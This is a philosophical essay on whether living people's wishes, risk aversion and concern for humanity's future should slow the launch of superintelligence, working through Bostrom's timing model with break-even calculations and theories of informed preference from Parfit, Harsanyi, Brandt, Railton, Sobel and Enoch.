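Some people avoid risk even when extra goods are worth as much to them as the first ones, which philosophers call pure risk aversion. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally but prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. His cousin values cookies the same way and takes the gamble. Thoma thinks both are rational. Similarly, a man might value his thousandth year as much as his next one and still be unwilling to risk the 40 years he can count on. A planner who gambled on his behalf would respect what he values but override a reasonable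 way of pursuing it, and Thoma regards this as an objectionable form of paternalism.

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) summarises a theory that allows for such people. Under the standard theory, expected utility, a rational person weights each possible benefit by its probability. Buchak's theory lets people weight it by a function of the probability, r(p), which expresses how much they care about the worse cases. In one of her examples r(p) = p², so a benefit with an 80% chance gets a weight of only 64%. Applying this function to superintelligence replaces 1 − x with (1 − x)² and lowers the threshold from 97% to 83%.

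The table gives the highest catastrophe risk at which launching now is still better than never launching. The second column of figures uses Bostrom's case of only 20 extra years.

| Attitude | 1,400 years after launch | 60 years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equal, no risk aversion | 97% | 33% |
| Extra years worth less (γ = 0.26) | 93% | 26% |
| Pure risk aversion (r(p) = p²) | 83% | 18% |
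| Both | 73% | 14% |

The squared function is only an illustration, not an estimate of how cautious people are. Still, the figures suggest that the philosophical dispute matters in practice when the possible gain is small. Even someone cautious in both ways would accept a terrible risk if offered 1,400 years, but for 20 extra years the same person would refuse a 15% risk that a risk-neutral person would readily accept.

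Buchak's critics object that people who follow her theory can end up accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains, and she spends the last part of her book answering them. Others defend expected utility by describing outcomes more fully. Thoma notes that Richard Pettigrew, for example, defends the idea that an outcome can include the gamble that led to it. Dying in a gamble one could have declined might then be worse than simply dying. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, think that expected utility rules out reasonable preferences but that Buchak's alternative has faults too. The disagreement is more about how to represent reasonable caution than about whether any exists. Pettigrew's approach also keeps caution as part of welfare, since it makes the gamble part of what is good or bad for the person.

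An experiment also suggests that the falling value of extra years does not explain people's caution well. Lipman and Attema (2019), in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, offered 201 business students imaginary gambles with their remaining lifetime. In one scenario, 61% turned down an even chance of gaining 11 hours or losing 10, but 79% accepted an even chance of gaining 10,000 hours or losing 100. If extra hours lost value fast enough to explain a general refusal of the first gamble, people should refuse the second as well. A more likely explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Many economists treat loss aversion as a bias to correct. Thoma replies that some people may really care more about losses, and that their choices alone can't show whether they do.

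A person who counts only interests has to decide whether to include pure risk aversion among them. Excluding it means telling some lung cancer patients that they are wrong about their own good just because they won't gamble. If it is included, interests depend partly on a person's own attitudes, which a table of death rates doesn't show. Including it seems better to me for cases like the cancer patients', and doing so doesn't require counting every poll answer.

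A man's unwillingness to risk his remaining 40 years is about his own life, but his wish that humans stay in charge of the world may not be.

### Poll answers as evidence

Someone who thinks opinions don't matter in themselves can still use them as evidence of what is good for people. Bostrom draws partly on what old people say to reject the idea that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy, so that further years add little. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them expected them to give up more, and patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to trade. Bostrom thinks people in this situation are best placed to judge what continued life is worth to them.

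By the same reasoning, the Minnesota truck driver who fears driverless trucks is well placed to judge what his job is worth to him. His judgment is some evidence of what he would lose if his work disappeared, though he can't report what a world with superintelligence is like, because no one has lived in one. Large majorities of Americans have similar concerns about protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

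These losses belong in the part of Bostrom's model that compares the quality of life before and after the launch. In his worked examples, life afterwards is at least as good as it is now. If it were worse, the result would again depend on how many years medicine adds. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and every year counts equally. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, launching is worse than never launching when life afterwards is less than about three-quarters as good as life today. If people can expect 1,400 years, launching is worse only when life afterwards is less than about 3% as good.

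People know a good deal about how much they would mind losing their work or their say in how the world is run, but much less about whether AI will take these away. Their answers to a question about pace depend both on how much they would mind these losses and on how likely they think the losses are. Someone who counts only interests would therefore learn more by asking people how many years of healthy life they would give up to keep their work, much as the Spanish researchers asked about illness.

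## The view that living people's wishes count directly against speed

When researchers ask people how many healthy years they would give up to keep their work, they treat the answers as information about what is good for those people. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that getting what one wants is itself part of a good life, so they would count a woman's wish that human beings go on running the world as well as her life expectancy.

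An advocate of speed will find it hard to exclude such wishes, because the calculation already includes some preferences. Bostrom uses evidence about what people want to decide how much a thousandth year of life is worth compared with the next one. If people's wishes settle that question, he needs a reason to ignore what the same people want for their children or for the world. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He finds Bostrom's focus on well-being almost as striking as the restriction to people alive today, and he thinks it is far from what most people prefer.

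Counting wishes also changes the size of the benefit. Häggström guesses that an average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. Someone who wants only an ordinary lifespan gains nothing from the extra 1,360 years in Bostrom's first model, so the inequality becomes (1 − x) · 40 > 40, and no risk above zero satisfies it. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit on acceptable risk would be 50%. Probably few people are that indifferent to a longer life, given that 58% of the Future of Life Institute's sample called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But a preference theorist can't assume that everyone wants 1,400 years.

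### Kulveit's three wishes

In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit complained that Bostrom had combined the person-affecting view with an impoverished theory of welfare. Kulveit said that people want happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people want these things, and he answered each point.

Asked about people's concern for their children, Bostrom said that people also want their parents to live well, which is a reason to hurry. In the paper, he expects these two concerns to roughly balance across the whole population.

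We can check this with the break-even rule. Consider a woman of 80 who has a 5% chance of dying in the coming year and her son of 50, whose chance is 0.4%. If a planner weighs each person's own survival equally and the catastrophe risk is small, a year's delay has to cut that risk by about 2.7 percentage points to break even, which is the average of their chances of dying. If each also cares half as much about the other as about themselves, both lives gain the same extra weight and the figure stays at 2.7. If the mother instead cares about her son as much as about herself, while he still cares half as much about her, his life has a weight of 2 and hers 1.5, and the required cut falls to about 2.4 points. So Bostrom's claim holds up fairly well even when parents love their children more than their children love them.

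But it covers only living relatives. A woman who hopes to have grandchildren someday also has a reason to want a safe launch, and no opposite wish offsets hers, because unborn relatives are not about to die of old age.

Bostrom replied that AI could do a good deal to help people understand the world, through better explanations and perhaps by enhancing their minds. Most people already live among devices and institutions they couldn't explain, and even the highly educated don't know how the universe works at the most basic level. This is a good answer to someone who wants explanations, but a weaker one to someone who wants the world to stay recognisable, or to change no faster than they can follow. Another commenter observed that many people, religious or not, are conservative about transformative technology, and may find superintelligence and biological immortality almost as repellent as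 the end of humanity. The commenter asked whether an analysis like Bostrom's should use these people's preferences or those of a committed transhumanist, someone who wants technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. A preference theorist has to use both, judging each life by the wishes of the person who lives it.

Bostrom's reply about the end of the world seems to me to miss the point.

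He said that this wish would need an analysis of which timing minimises the risk of extinction, which he had left for a possible later paper. But that analysis extends concern to possible future generations, whereas Kulveit was talking about a wish of people who exist now. If satisfying people's wishes is part of what is good for them, this wish belongs in the person-affecting analysis.

### Whether the living care about humanity's future

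Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom had posted the paper, objected that the person-affecting view should not be the basis of society's decisions, and luckily isn't. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually decide on an even narrower basis, giving little weight to people who might live in future millennia and not much to living people in other countries. Habryka answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis that leaves it out does not match the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. He cited climate rules aimed at effects decades away and plans to contain nuclear waste for centuries as evidence that governments care too. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for the present population, and may even leave future generations worse off on balance by running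 up debt.

Habryka granted that governments care less about future people than about present ones, and guessed that he did too, but he argued that this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and was confident that practically all of them would call it a catastrophe. The example is well chosen because nobody in it dies early, so little would be lost in a count of healthy years. Anyone who still finds the prospect terrible wants something that the count leaves out.

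Another commenter thought that most people care mostly about themselves, their families and their friends, who already exist. If so, it makes little difference whether a person-affecting view counts welfare or preferences, because people mostly want the living to fare well. Habryka replied that the two versions would coincide only if people did not care about having children, leaving a legacy or the generations after them. He thought people's concern for humanity's future was strong, though not very coherent. The other commenter accepted that people have some such concern, but saw little evidence in their spending, birth rates or political debate that it was strong. The commenter argued that for this concern to prevail, it would have to override people's interest in whether they develop Alzheimer's disease or whether their parents die.

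### What a wish for humanity's survival is worth

A wish for humanity to survive does not have to override the wish to stay alive in order to change the best launch date. Even a weaker wish can change it, because it adds to the case for waiting.

Suppose a person values humanity's survival w times as much as coming through the launch alive herself. As before, d is her chance of dying in the coming year, p is the present catastrophe risk, and c is the cut in risk that a year's delay brings. Waiting is better, by her own wishes, when

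(1 − d)(1 − p + c) + w(1 − p + c) > (1 − p) + w(1 − p)

which rearranges to c > d(1 − p)/(1 − d + w), or very nearly c > d(1 − p)/(1 + w). If she cares equally about the two (w = 1), she needs only about half the reduction in risk that a purely self-interested person would need. For someone with a 1% yearly chance of death, and a catastrophe risk that falls by a tenth each year, the time to launch comes when the risk has reached about 5% instead of about 9%, which takes some six years longer. Even if w is only 0.25, the required reduction shrinks by a fifth.

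A commenter under Bostrom's post tried something similar with his first timing model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth a year, this moved the launch from eight months away to 11 years away. Under the same assumption, no launch in Bostrom's table came sooner than four years from now. The commenter called the method crude, and the sacrifice is larger than "10%" may suggest, since a person's chance of living to see a successful launch drops in the model from about 80% to about 71%. Still, the result shows how much the short delays depend on people wanting nothing beyond their own survival.

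This view gives no weight to possible people. One participant in the LessWrong thread used Habryka as an example, arguing that if he exists and cares strongly about humanity's long-run survival, a person-affecting view that respects people's life goals has to count that in favour of survival. A contributor to the discussion of *Common sense cases where hypothetical future people matter*, drawing on the philosopher Johann Frick, makes a similar claim about value in general. On this account, things are good when they stand in the right relation to people's interests or goals, so the importance of the long-run future depends on existing people's interests and goals.

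On this account, a child who might be born in 2300 has no claim of her own. If humanity dies out before then, the loss falls on people alive today who wanted it to continue. The size of that loss depends only on how many living people mind and how much they mind, not on how many trillions of lives the future could have held, as it would for someone who counts possible people. A loss limited in this way could justify waiting for years or decades, but probably not for millennia. The reason for waiting would also disappear if people stopped caring, and some philosophers will think this makes the case for humanity's survival depend on the wrong thing.

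The wish also gives people a reason to distinguish a 20% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Bostrom's basic model treats the two as equal because the expected number of deaths is the same. A commenter argued that anyone with even a slight concern for future generations should think the gamble is worse, since survivors of the certain loss could rebuild. Yet almost everyone would call it monstrous to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the consequences match, and that killing some people and sparing others produces very unequal outcomes. His reply explains why someone might object more to the killing, but it does not answer the commenter's point that extinction leaves no one to rebuild.

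### How bad people judge extinction to be

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested whether other people agree in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of studies with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. The commenter who doubted Habryka cited the paper as evidence that the public does not share his concern.

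Participants compared a future with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. To test whether people find extinction "uniquely bad", the researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying. In the main British experiment, only 23% thought the second difference was greater.

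The share of people who found extinction uniquely bad rose when the researchers changed the question. It was nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which is close to Habryka's example of universal infertility. The researchers reminded another group to think about long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and have a long future, but that extinction would leave no future. About half of this group found extinction uniquely bad. The share was about three-quarters when the researchers described a long future far better than the present.

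The 23% is weaker evidence against Habryka than it looks. Going from no catastrophe to the loss of 80% of people involves four times as many deaths as going from there to extinction. Someone who counts every death equally, and also thinks the end of humanity is in itself as bad as the deaths of half the world's population, would score the first step as 80 and the second as 20 + 50 = 70, and so would answer with the majority. The question therefore identifies only people with an extremely strong concern for humanity's survival, while the break-even rule shows that a much weaker concern can justify extra delay.

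The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret. Schubert, Caviola and Faber think that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and consider the long term only when prompted. Some participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the right answer. On either explanation, a few sentences doubled the share, which is awkward for anyone who wants to count wishes just as people report them. Those who count only informed wishes would have to decide whether the prompted answer has more authority.

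The result for the better future also bears on the argument for acceleration, whose advocates describe a world of health and plenty after superintelligence. A more convincing description may lead people to think that humanity has more to lose from a failed launch.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) studied a related question in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, with participants in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be about 30% for prevention to become the highest priority. These results fit a real but limited concern for humanity's future, somewhere between what Habryka and his opponent describe.

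### Which wishes are part of a person's good

People's strong desire for humanity to survive doesn't show that its survival makes their own lives go better. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels for her and strongly wants her to recover. They never meet again, and much later, without his knowing, she recovers. If every satisfied wish improves a person's life, her recovery has made Parfit's life better, which he finds hard to believe.

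He contrasts this with what he calls the success theory, which counts only a person's desires about their own life. A father may try to give his son a good education but instead leave him unable to get a job, and never find out. On this theory, the son's trouble is bad for the father too, because the father has failed at something he was trying to do with his life.

By this test, it matters why a person wants slower AI. The Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job has a wish about his own life, and so does someone who wants to understand the world she lives in. A general wish that human beings should stay in charge, held by someone who does nothing about it, looks more like Parfit's wish for the stranger. That wish could pass the test if the person had spent ten years campaigning for it, but most people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast have presumably not made slowing it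 down one of their life's projects.

Mark Overvold raised a different problem in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980). If whatever a person most wants, all things considered, is best for that person, then nobody who acts freely and with full knowledge can sacrifice their own interests. A grandmother of 80 might want AI to wait ten years so that her grandchildren will be safer, knowing that she will probably die first. It seems obvious that she is giving something up for them, but a theory that counts her wish towards her own good implies that the delay may be best for her.

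Overvold's solution was to count only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed. The grandmother's desire to be alive in ten years passes this test, but her desire for slower AI fails because AI could go slower without her. This strict test favours the advocate of speed because it counts the wish to go on living, though it also counts the wish not to die in a catastrophe.

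Ronald Dworkin's objection to counting external preferences, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), concerns fairness more than welfare. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire swimmers. Dworkin argues that if the town counts their wishes, the swimmers benefit twice, once from their own preference and once from other people's. People then get more than an equal share of consideration if others admire or love them, and less if others despise them.

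The extra weights in the example of the mother and son come from this kind of counting. The son's life had a weight of 2 because his mother loved him. An old man with no family would have a weight of 1, though he might need the medicine just as badly. Bostrom notes that very old people may have outlived many of the friends who cared about them. An advocate of speed who uses Dworkin's argument to set aside people's wishes about humanity must therefore also set aside their wishes to save their parents.

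The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that counting a neighbour's support for the swimmers counts the neighbour once, and that ignoring it would leave the neighbour out. The charge of double counting is also weaker when the wish concerns future generations, because the person-affecting view gives them no weight of their own. A living person's wish on their behalf therefore can't count them twice. Dworkin's worry applies better to the wishes of someone who thinks nobody should live for centuries. If that opinion counted against speed, a dying man's chance of a cure would depend partly on whether strangers approved of long lives.

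John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference utilitarianism, excluded much less. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he left out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about others out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't require helping that person hurt another. A wish to slow AI just to see its billionaire owners fail would therefore not count. A wish to slow it out of concern for workers or humanity would count, even though a delay might lead to deaths, because people with that concern aren't hoping for the deaths.

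None of these writers was discussing AI. The table applies their tests to some reasons for wanting it to go slower.

| Reason for the wish | Parfit's success theory | Overvold | Dworkin | Harsanyi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep my job | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| To live in a world I understand | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| To keep my grandchildren safe | Counts if caring for them is one of my aims in life | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
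| To let humanity survive | Counts if I have made it my project | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| To stop others from living for centuries | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if it comes from ill will |

Polls on the pace of AI do not separate these reasons, so nobody can say what share of the 64% in the AP-NORC poll have wishes that would count under each test. The personal reasons pass every test, and they are common. Nearly eight in ten people in that poll thought it very important for the government to protect workers, though many of them may have been thinking of other people's jobs. A preference theorist who adopts a strict test can therefore still count some wishes against speed, but has to leave out much of what Kulveit and Habryka had in mind.

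Defenders of the argument from the polls could instead drop the claim that satisfying these wishes makes anyone's life better. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, suggests that a public standard of welfare should, as far as is reasonable, cover what each person wants *for herself* and give those things the same relative importance she does. This is compatible with a separate principle about what she wants for others. The argument's first premise would then become "an outcome is better to the extent that it gives living people what they want", whether or not they benefit. Parfit's stranger and Overvold's point about self-sacrifice don't undermine this version, since the delay can be better because the grandmother wants it, even though it is worse for her. Dworkin's objection still applies.

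The revised premise also requires comparing the strength of people's wishes. The grandmother may want both to live and for her grandchildren to be safe, and only she can say how she would trade one for the other. Comparing wishes between people is even harder, because a pollster records the same "too fast" from someone who is mildly uneasy and from someone who lies awake worrying.

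## The view that uninformed wishes should be discounted

A pollster records the same "too fast" from someone who has followed AI research for years and from someone who has just seen an alarming film. Most preference theorists would not give the two answers equal weight, because they don't think that getting what one wants is always good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but would not benefit from it, because, unknown to her, they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. People can also fail to want what they would enjoy, like a man who has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it.

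Theorists who take such cases seriously count only informed preferences. They think a person's good depends on what that person wants, so they can't dismiss the polls as mere opinion, but they also can't add up the answers as they stand.

### Four accounts of an informed wish

Harsanyi starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that what is good or bad for a person ultimately depends on that person's own wants. But he thinks it would be absurd to have the same duty to satisfy people's unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones, so he distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are the ones they act on, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion that hinders rational choice. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care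 and were in a suitable state of mind. Harsanyi counts only true preferences, which are still the person's own.

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives an ordinary example. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon help. In Harsanyi's terms, Lonnie's manifest preference is for milk and his true preference is for clear fluids.

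In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy for finding out which desires are rational. Lonnie would repeatedly picture what the milk was going to do to his stomach, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone telling him what he ought to value. His craving for the milk would be rational if it survived this, however odd it seemed to anyone else, and irrational if it faded. Brandt requires people to face only the facts that are available to them, which is important for AI.

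Railton imagines an adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. What is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. This may differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. He doesn't need more information, because he already has all of it, but he might well want Lonnie to seek some.

James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), counts the desires that people form when they appreciate the nature of what they desire. Lonnie's craving fails this test because he wrongly imagines that the milk would soothe him. Griffin also ties desire more closely to value than the others do. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) attributes to him the view that it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable or good. If a woman knew all the facts about a thousand healthy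 years and still had no interest in them, an advocate of faster AI who followed Griffin could argue that she had failed to appreciate them, while one who followed Brandt would have to accept her indifference.

### What better information would do to a wish for slower AI

Most people who want slower AI probably want it largely because of what they think it would prevent, so the weight of their wish depends on whether they are right. For example, a woman who wants to live as long as possible might have a 1% chance of dying each year and expect another 1,400 years of life after a successful launch of superintelligence. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% today, launching now gives her 0.9 · 1,400 = 1,260 expected years.

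If the launch comes five years later, she has a 95.1% chance of living to see it, and she can expect about 4.9 years of life in the meantime. Suppose that five years of safety work would halve the risk to 5%. Her expected years are then

4.9 + 0.951 · 0.95 · 1,400 ≈ 1,270

and she should want to wait. But if the work would lower the risk only to 9%, they are

4.9 + 0.951 · 0.91 · 1,400 ≈ 1,216

and she should want the launch now. Her aim is the same in both cases, but the pace that serves it is the opposite. The five-year delay is worth it to her only if it brings the risk below about 5.7%.

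The table adds two more sets of beliefs she might have.

| Risk now | Risk in five years | Expected years, launch now | Expected years, launch in five years | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 1,372 | 1,336 | Now |
| 10% | 9% | 1,260 | 1,216 | Now |
| 10% | 5% | 1,260 | 1,270 | Wait |
| 50% | 45% | 700 | 737 | Wait |

If the risk is only 2%, she should not wait five years even for perfect safety. If it is 50%, a cut of five percentage points is more than enough to justify the wait. So she could be wrong to want a delay because she overestimates the risk or how much the delay would reduce it. Someone who wants faster AI could be wrong because they underestimate either one. Polls that ask whether AI is moving too fast don't measure what people believe about either number.

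Information makes less difference to a wish for something as an end. A man who wants human beings to govern themselves might learn everything about AI and still want that just as much. His wish would pass Brandt's test, and Harsanyi would exclude it only if it were antisocial. Requiring wishes to be informed therefore doesn't rule out the wishes Kulveit and Habryka said people have. Whether such wishes are part of a person's own good is a separate question.

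Fear is a harder case because it is often a sensible response to the facts. Harsanyi discounts preferences that come from strong emotions when these hinder rational choice, and an advocate of speed might say that dread of AI does this. Brandt's procedure at least offers a way to tell whether it does. If a man's dread comes from a film, it may fade once he has thought often and vividly about how AI systems work and how they fail. If it grows instead, his wish for slower AI passes Brandt's test.

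Better information might also give people wishes they don't have now. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, which reprints Harsanyi's essay, Sen and Williams (1982) point out that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to think of desiring it. Similarly, people who have always expected to die by 90 may have taught themselves not to want longer lives. Häggström's average person, who finds the prospect of living to 1,000 absurd, could be like the man who has never tried pineapple, or he could have thought about it and meant what he said.

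Railton uses the story of Lonnie, who falls ill abroad, to explain how people's wants move closer to their interests through trial and error. Lonnie drinks milk and feels worse. Later he happens to buy some 7-Up, drinks it and wakes up much better, so he may want it the next time he is ill abroad. Many people have learned what they think of chatbots in the same way. But nobody has lived for several centuries, and a failed launch of superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it, so claims about what fully informed people would want are much more speculative for very long lives and superintelligence than for Lonnie's choice of drink.

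### Whether an informed self speaks for the actual person

Philosophers have also questioned whether the idea of a fully informed person makes sense. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the approach was unworkable. For example, to know which of her possible first kisses would be best, a woman's informed self would have to experience each of them as someone who had never kissed anyone, which she could not do after the first.

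Connie Rosati extended this worry to whole lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* under the same title, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. It takes a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

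The choice about AI seems to involve this kind of comparison. Many people plan their lives knowing they have several decades left, which affects when they have children and what they think is worth finishing. Someone with 40 years left and someone with 1,400 might each be unable to imagine what the other's life is like from the inside.

Rosati's other objection is that the informed self may not care about the same things as the actual person. Norlin compares this to a woman who hates chocolate. An imaginary version of her who is obsessed with chocolate would want her to order a chocolate pie, but that gives her no reason to order one. Shemmer imagines a man whose informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self wants him to convert too, but he has no reason to do so.

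Suppose a grandmother's informed self were an enthusiastic transhumanist. If the facts permitted this enthusiasm but did not require it, the enthusiasm would not be evidence of what is good for her. But she would have good reason to listen if her informed self wanted faster AI because it would give her more time with her grandchildren, which she already wants, and because the danger was much smaller than the grandmother had thought. Shemmer similarly requires that the informed self give only advice it could justify, at least in principle, to somebody the actual person has reason to trust.

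Shemmer also asks what standards the informed self should use. If Lonnie-Plus wants leisure for himself and hard work for Lonnie, this may only show that he is perverse. Requiring him to be benevolent seems natural but is circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for Lonnie, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

Railton anticipated some of these difficulties. He points out that people can give fairly definite answers about how a small change in belief would alter a desire. If Lonnie learned what the milk would do, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps such answers can be extended to complete information if the order in which a person learns things makes no difference, which Railton admits is a big "if".

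Norlin replies more simply that the objections affect only theories that demand complete information, not those that ask only for what the person is capable of knowing. The more modest kind of theory is also the only one that is much use for deciding the pace of AI. Complete information would include whether the launch will succeed. An informed self who knew that it would succeed tomorrow would want it tomorrow, and one who knew that it would fail in any year before 2040 would want to wait until then. Neither would need a figure like 10%. People who must choose without this knowledge can only ask what someone who had carefully considered the available evidence would want, and that person might still be wrong.

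### Enoch's challenge

Even if an informed self makes sense, preference theorists have to explain why its wishes should count instead of the actual person's. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compares improving someone's desires to changing the batteries in a watch. New batteries can make the watch more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If things are good for Lonnie because he wants them, it is unclear what there is to correct. Enoch suspects that theorists correct people's desires to reach answers they already have, such as that milk is bad for Lonnie, and that these answers don't come from anyone's desires.

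Sobel had criticised informed-desire theories himself, but he defended them against this charge. He argued that a person who wants something because of a false idea of it doesn't want the thing as it is. He compares correcting for such mistakes to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tastes them, so that she gets an accurate impression of each. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will choose. Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

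Sobel also discusses Donald Hubin's alternative, which keeps people's actual basic wants and uses information only to find out what would satisfy them. Hubin's approach avoids much of the difficulty in the worked example, since the woman already wants to live and needs to correct only her beliefs about safety work. It helps less with someone like Häggström's average person, whose basic wants might change.

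Enoch's suspicion applies to anyone who cites informed wishes in the dispute over AI. An advocate of speed could call people uninformed as long as they wanted delay, and a campaigner for a ban could do the same until they agreed with Yudkowsky. Sobel's ice cream test suggests a fairer standard. The information should give people a more accurate picture of what slower and faster AI would bring, and no one should select it to produce a particular answer.

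This standard also helps in judging the answers people gave after being reminded of humanity's long-term prospects in the extinction study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber. Those answers deserve more weight if the reminder drew people's attention to something true that they had overlooked, and less if they took it as a hint about which answer was expected.

### The charge of paternalism

Discounting uninformed wishes requires someone to decide which wishes are uninformed. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* mentions the charge that such theories lead economists to endorse unjustified paternalism, or interference with people for their own good. Defenders can reply that saying what is good for Lonnie doesn't give anyone permission to take away his milk.

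This reply is less convincing when the theory is a guide to public decisions, as Harsanyi's is. He wants society to promote people's true preferences, but he admits that we often lack reliable information about their manifest preferences and know even less about their true ones. A government that set the pace of AI by what its citizens would want if they were better informed would be guessing about millions of people, and it could easily mistake its own preferences for theirs.

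Sen and Williams think that utilitarians neglect autonomy in any case. They write that individuals matter no more in utilitarian theory than individual petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. Harsanyi makes some room for autonomy by giving free choice a value of its own, V. If one course of action produces an outcome worth W₁ and a person prefers another worth only W₂, the second is still permissible provided that

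W₂ + V ≥ W₁

Harsanyi was thinking of someone who would rather read a novel than spend the evening helping the poor, but the formula can be extended to the woman in the worked example. Suppose she insists on a five-year delay that would cut the risk only to 9%. She loses about 44 expected years by her mistake, so V would have to be worth at least 44 years to her. That is only 3.5% of what she can expect from an immediate launch, but it is more than the 40 years the average person has left today. Whether it seems too much to give up for a say in the matter depends on whether one believes in the 1,400 years.

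Lonnie's case is also simpler because nobody else has to drink the milk, whereas the pace of AI is much the same for everyone. If a government delays AI because of this woman's mistaken belief, her neighbour with cancer has to wait as well, and if it ignores her, she has to face a danger she wanted to avoid. Deferring to people's actual wishes about AI therefore involves more than leaving them alone, which is all it would take with Lonnie.

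### A discounted wish for delay is not a wish for speed

Excluding uninformed wishes weakens the case for delay to some extent, but ignoring someone's wish for delay doesn't mean that she wants speed. The same rule also excludes uninformed wishes for speed, and there is no obvious reason to think that the few people who want AI to move faster have considered the evidence more carefully than the rest.

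The fact that milk would make Lonnie worse is not enough to determine what he would want instead if he were informed. Lonnie-Plus also has to know that Lonnie is dehydrated. Similarly, to show that the woman would want faster AI if she were informed, an advocate of speed has to show that she wants a much longer life, that superintelligence would probably provide it, that a delay would reduce the risk by less than her break-even amount, and that her other informed wishes, such as those about her grandchildren, would not make her prefer slower AI anyway.

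The Future of Life Institute's survey offers some evidence for the first part, since most respondents liked the idea of ending ageing and death. People like Barnett and Kokotajlo disagree about the rest. If Barnett is right about the facts, a woman who mainly wants to live longer would probably want faster AI development once she understood them. But anyone who tells her so is relying on Barnett's beliefs about AI, and her supposed informed wish adds no evidence for those beliefs.

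### When the experts disagree

Any doctor could say what Lonnie would want if he knew the facts, but nobody is in that position with AI. Kokotajlo and Barnett had both thought about a pause far more than most poll respondents, yet they disagreed widely about how much it would reduce the risk. Railton suggests that people's desires tend to become more similar as their beliefs do, so a complete set of beliefs might settle what a person would want. By the same reasoning, if the evidence leaves careful people with very different beliefs about the risk, it doesn't settle what an informed person would want.

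A person could give some weight to each side. If she has a 1% chance of dying each year, a year's pause has to cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point to be worthwhile for her. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Kokotajlo is right and the pause would cut it by ten points, that alone gives her an expected cut of one point. She can therefore think Barnett is probably right and still have reason to favour a pause.

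But she also has to consider that a pause might make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could backfire. For instance, hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly and dangerously afterward. A one-in-ten chance that the pause would raise the risk by ten points would cancel out the one-in-ten chance that it would lower it by ten. Her informed wish then depends on how she judges two rather unlikely outcomes, about which there is little evidence.

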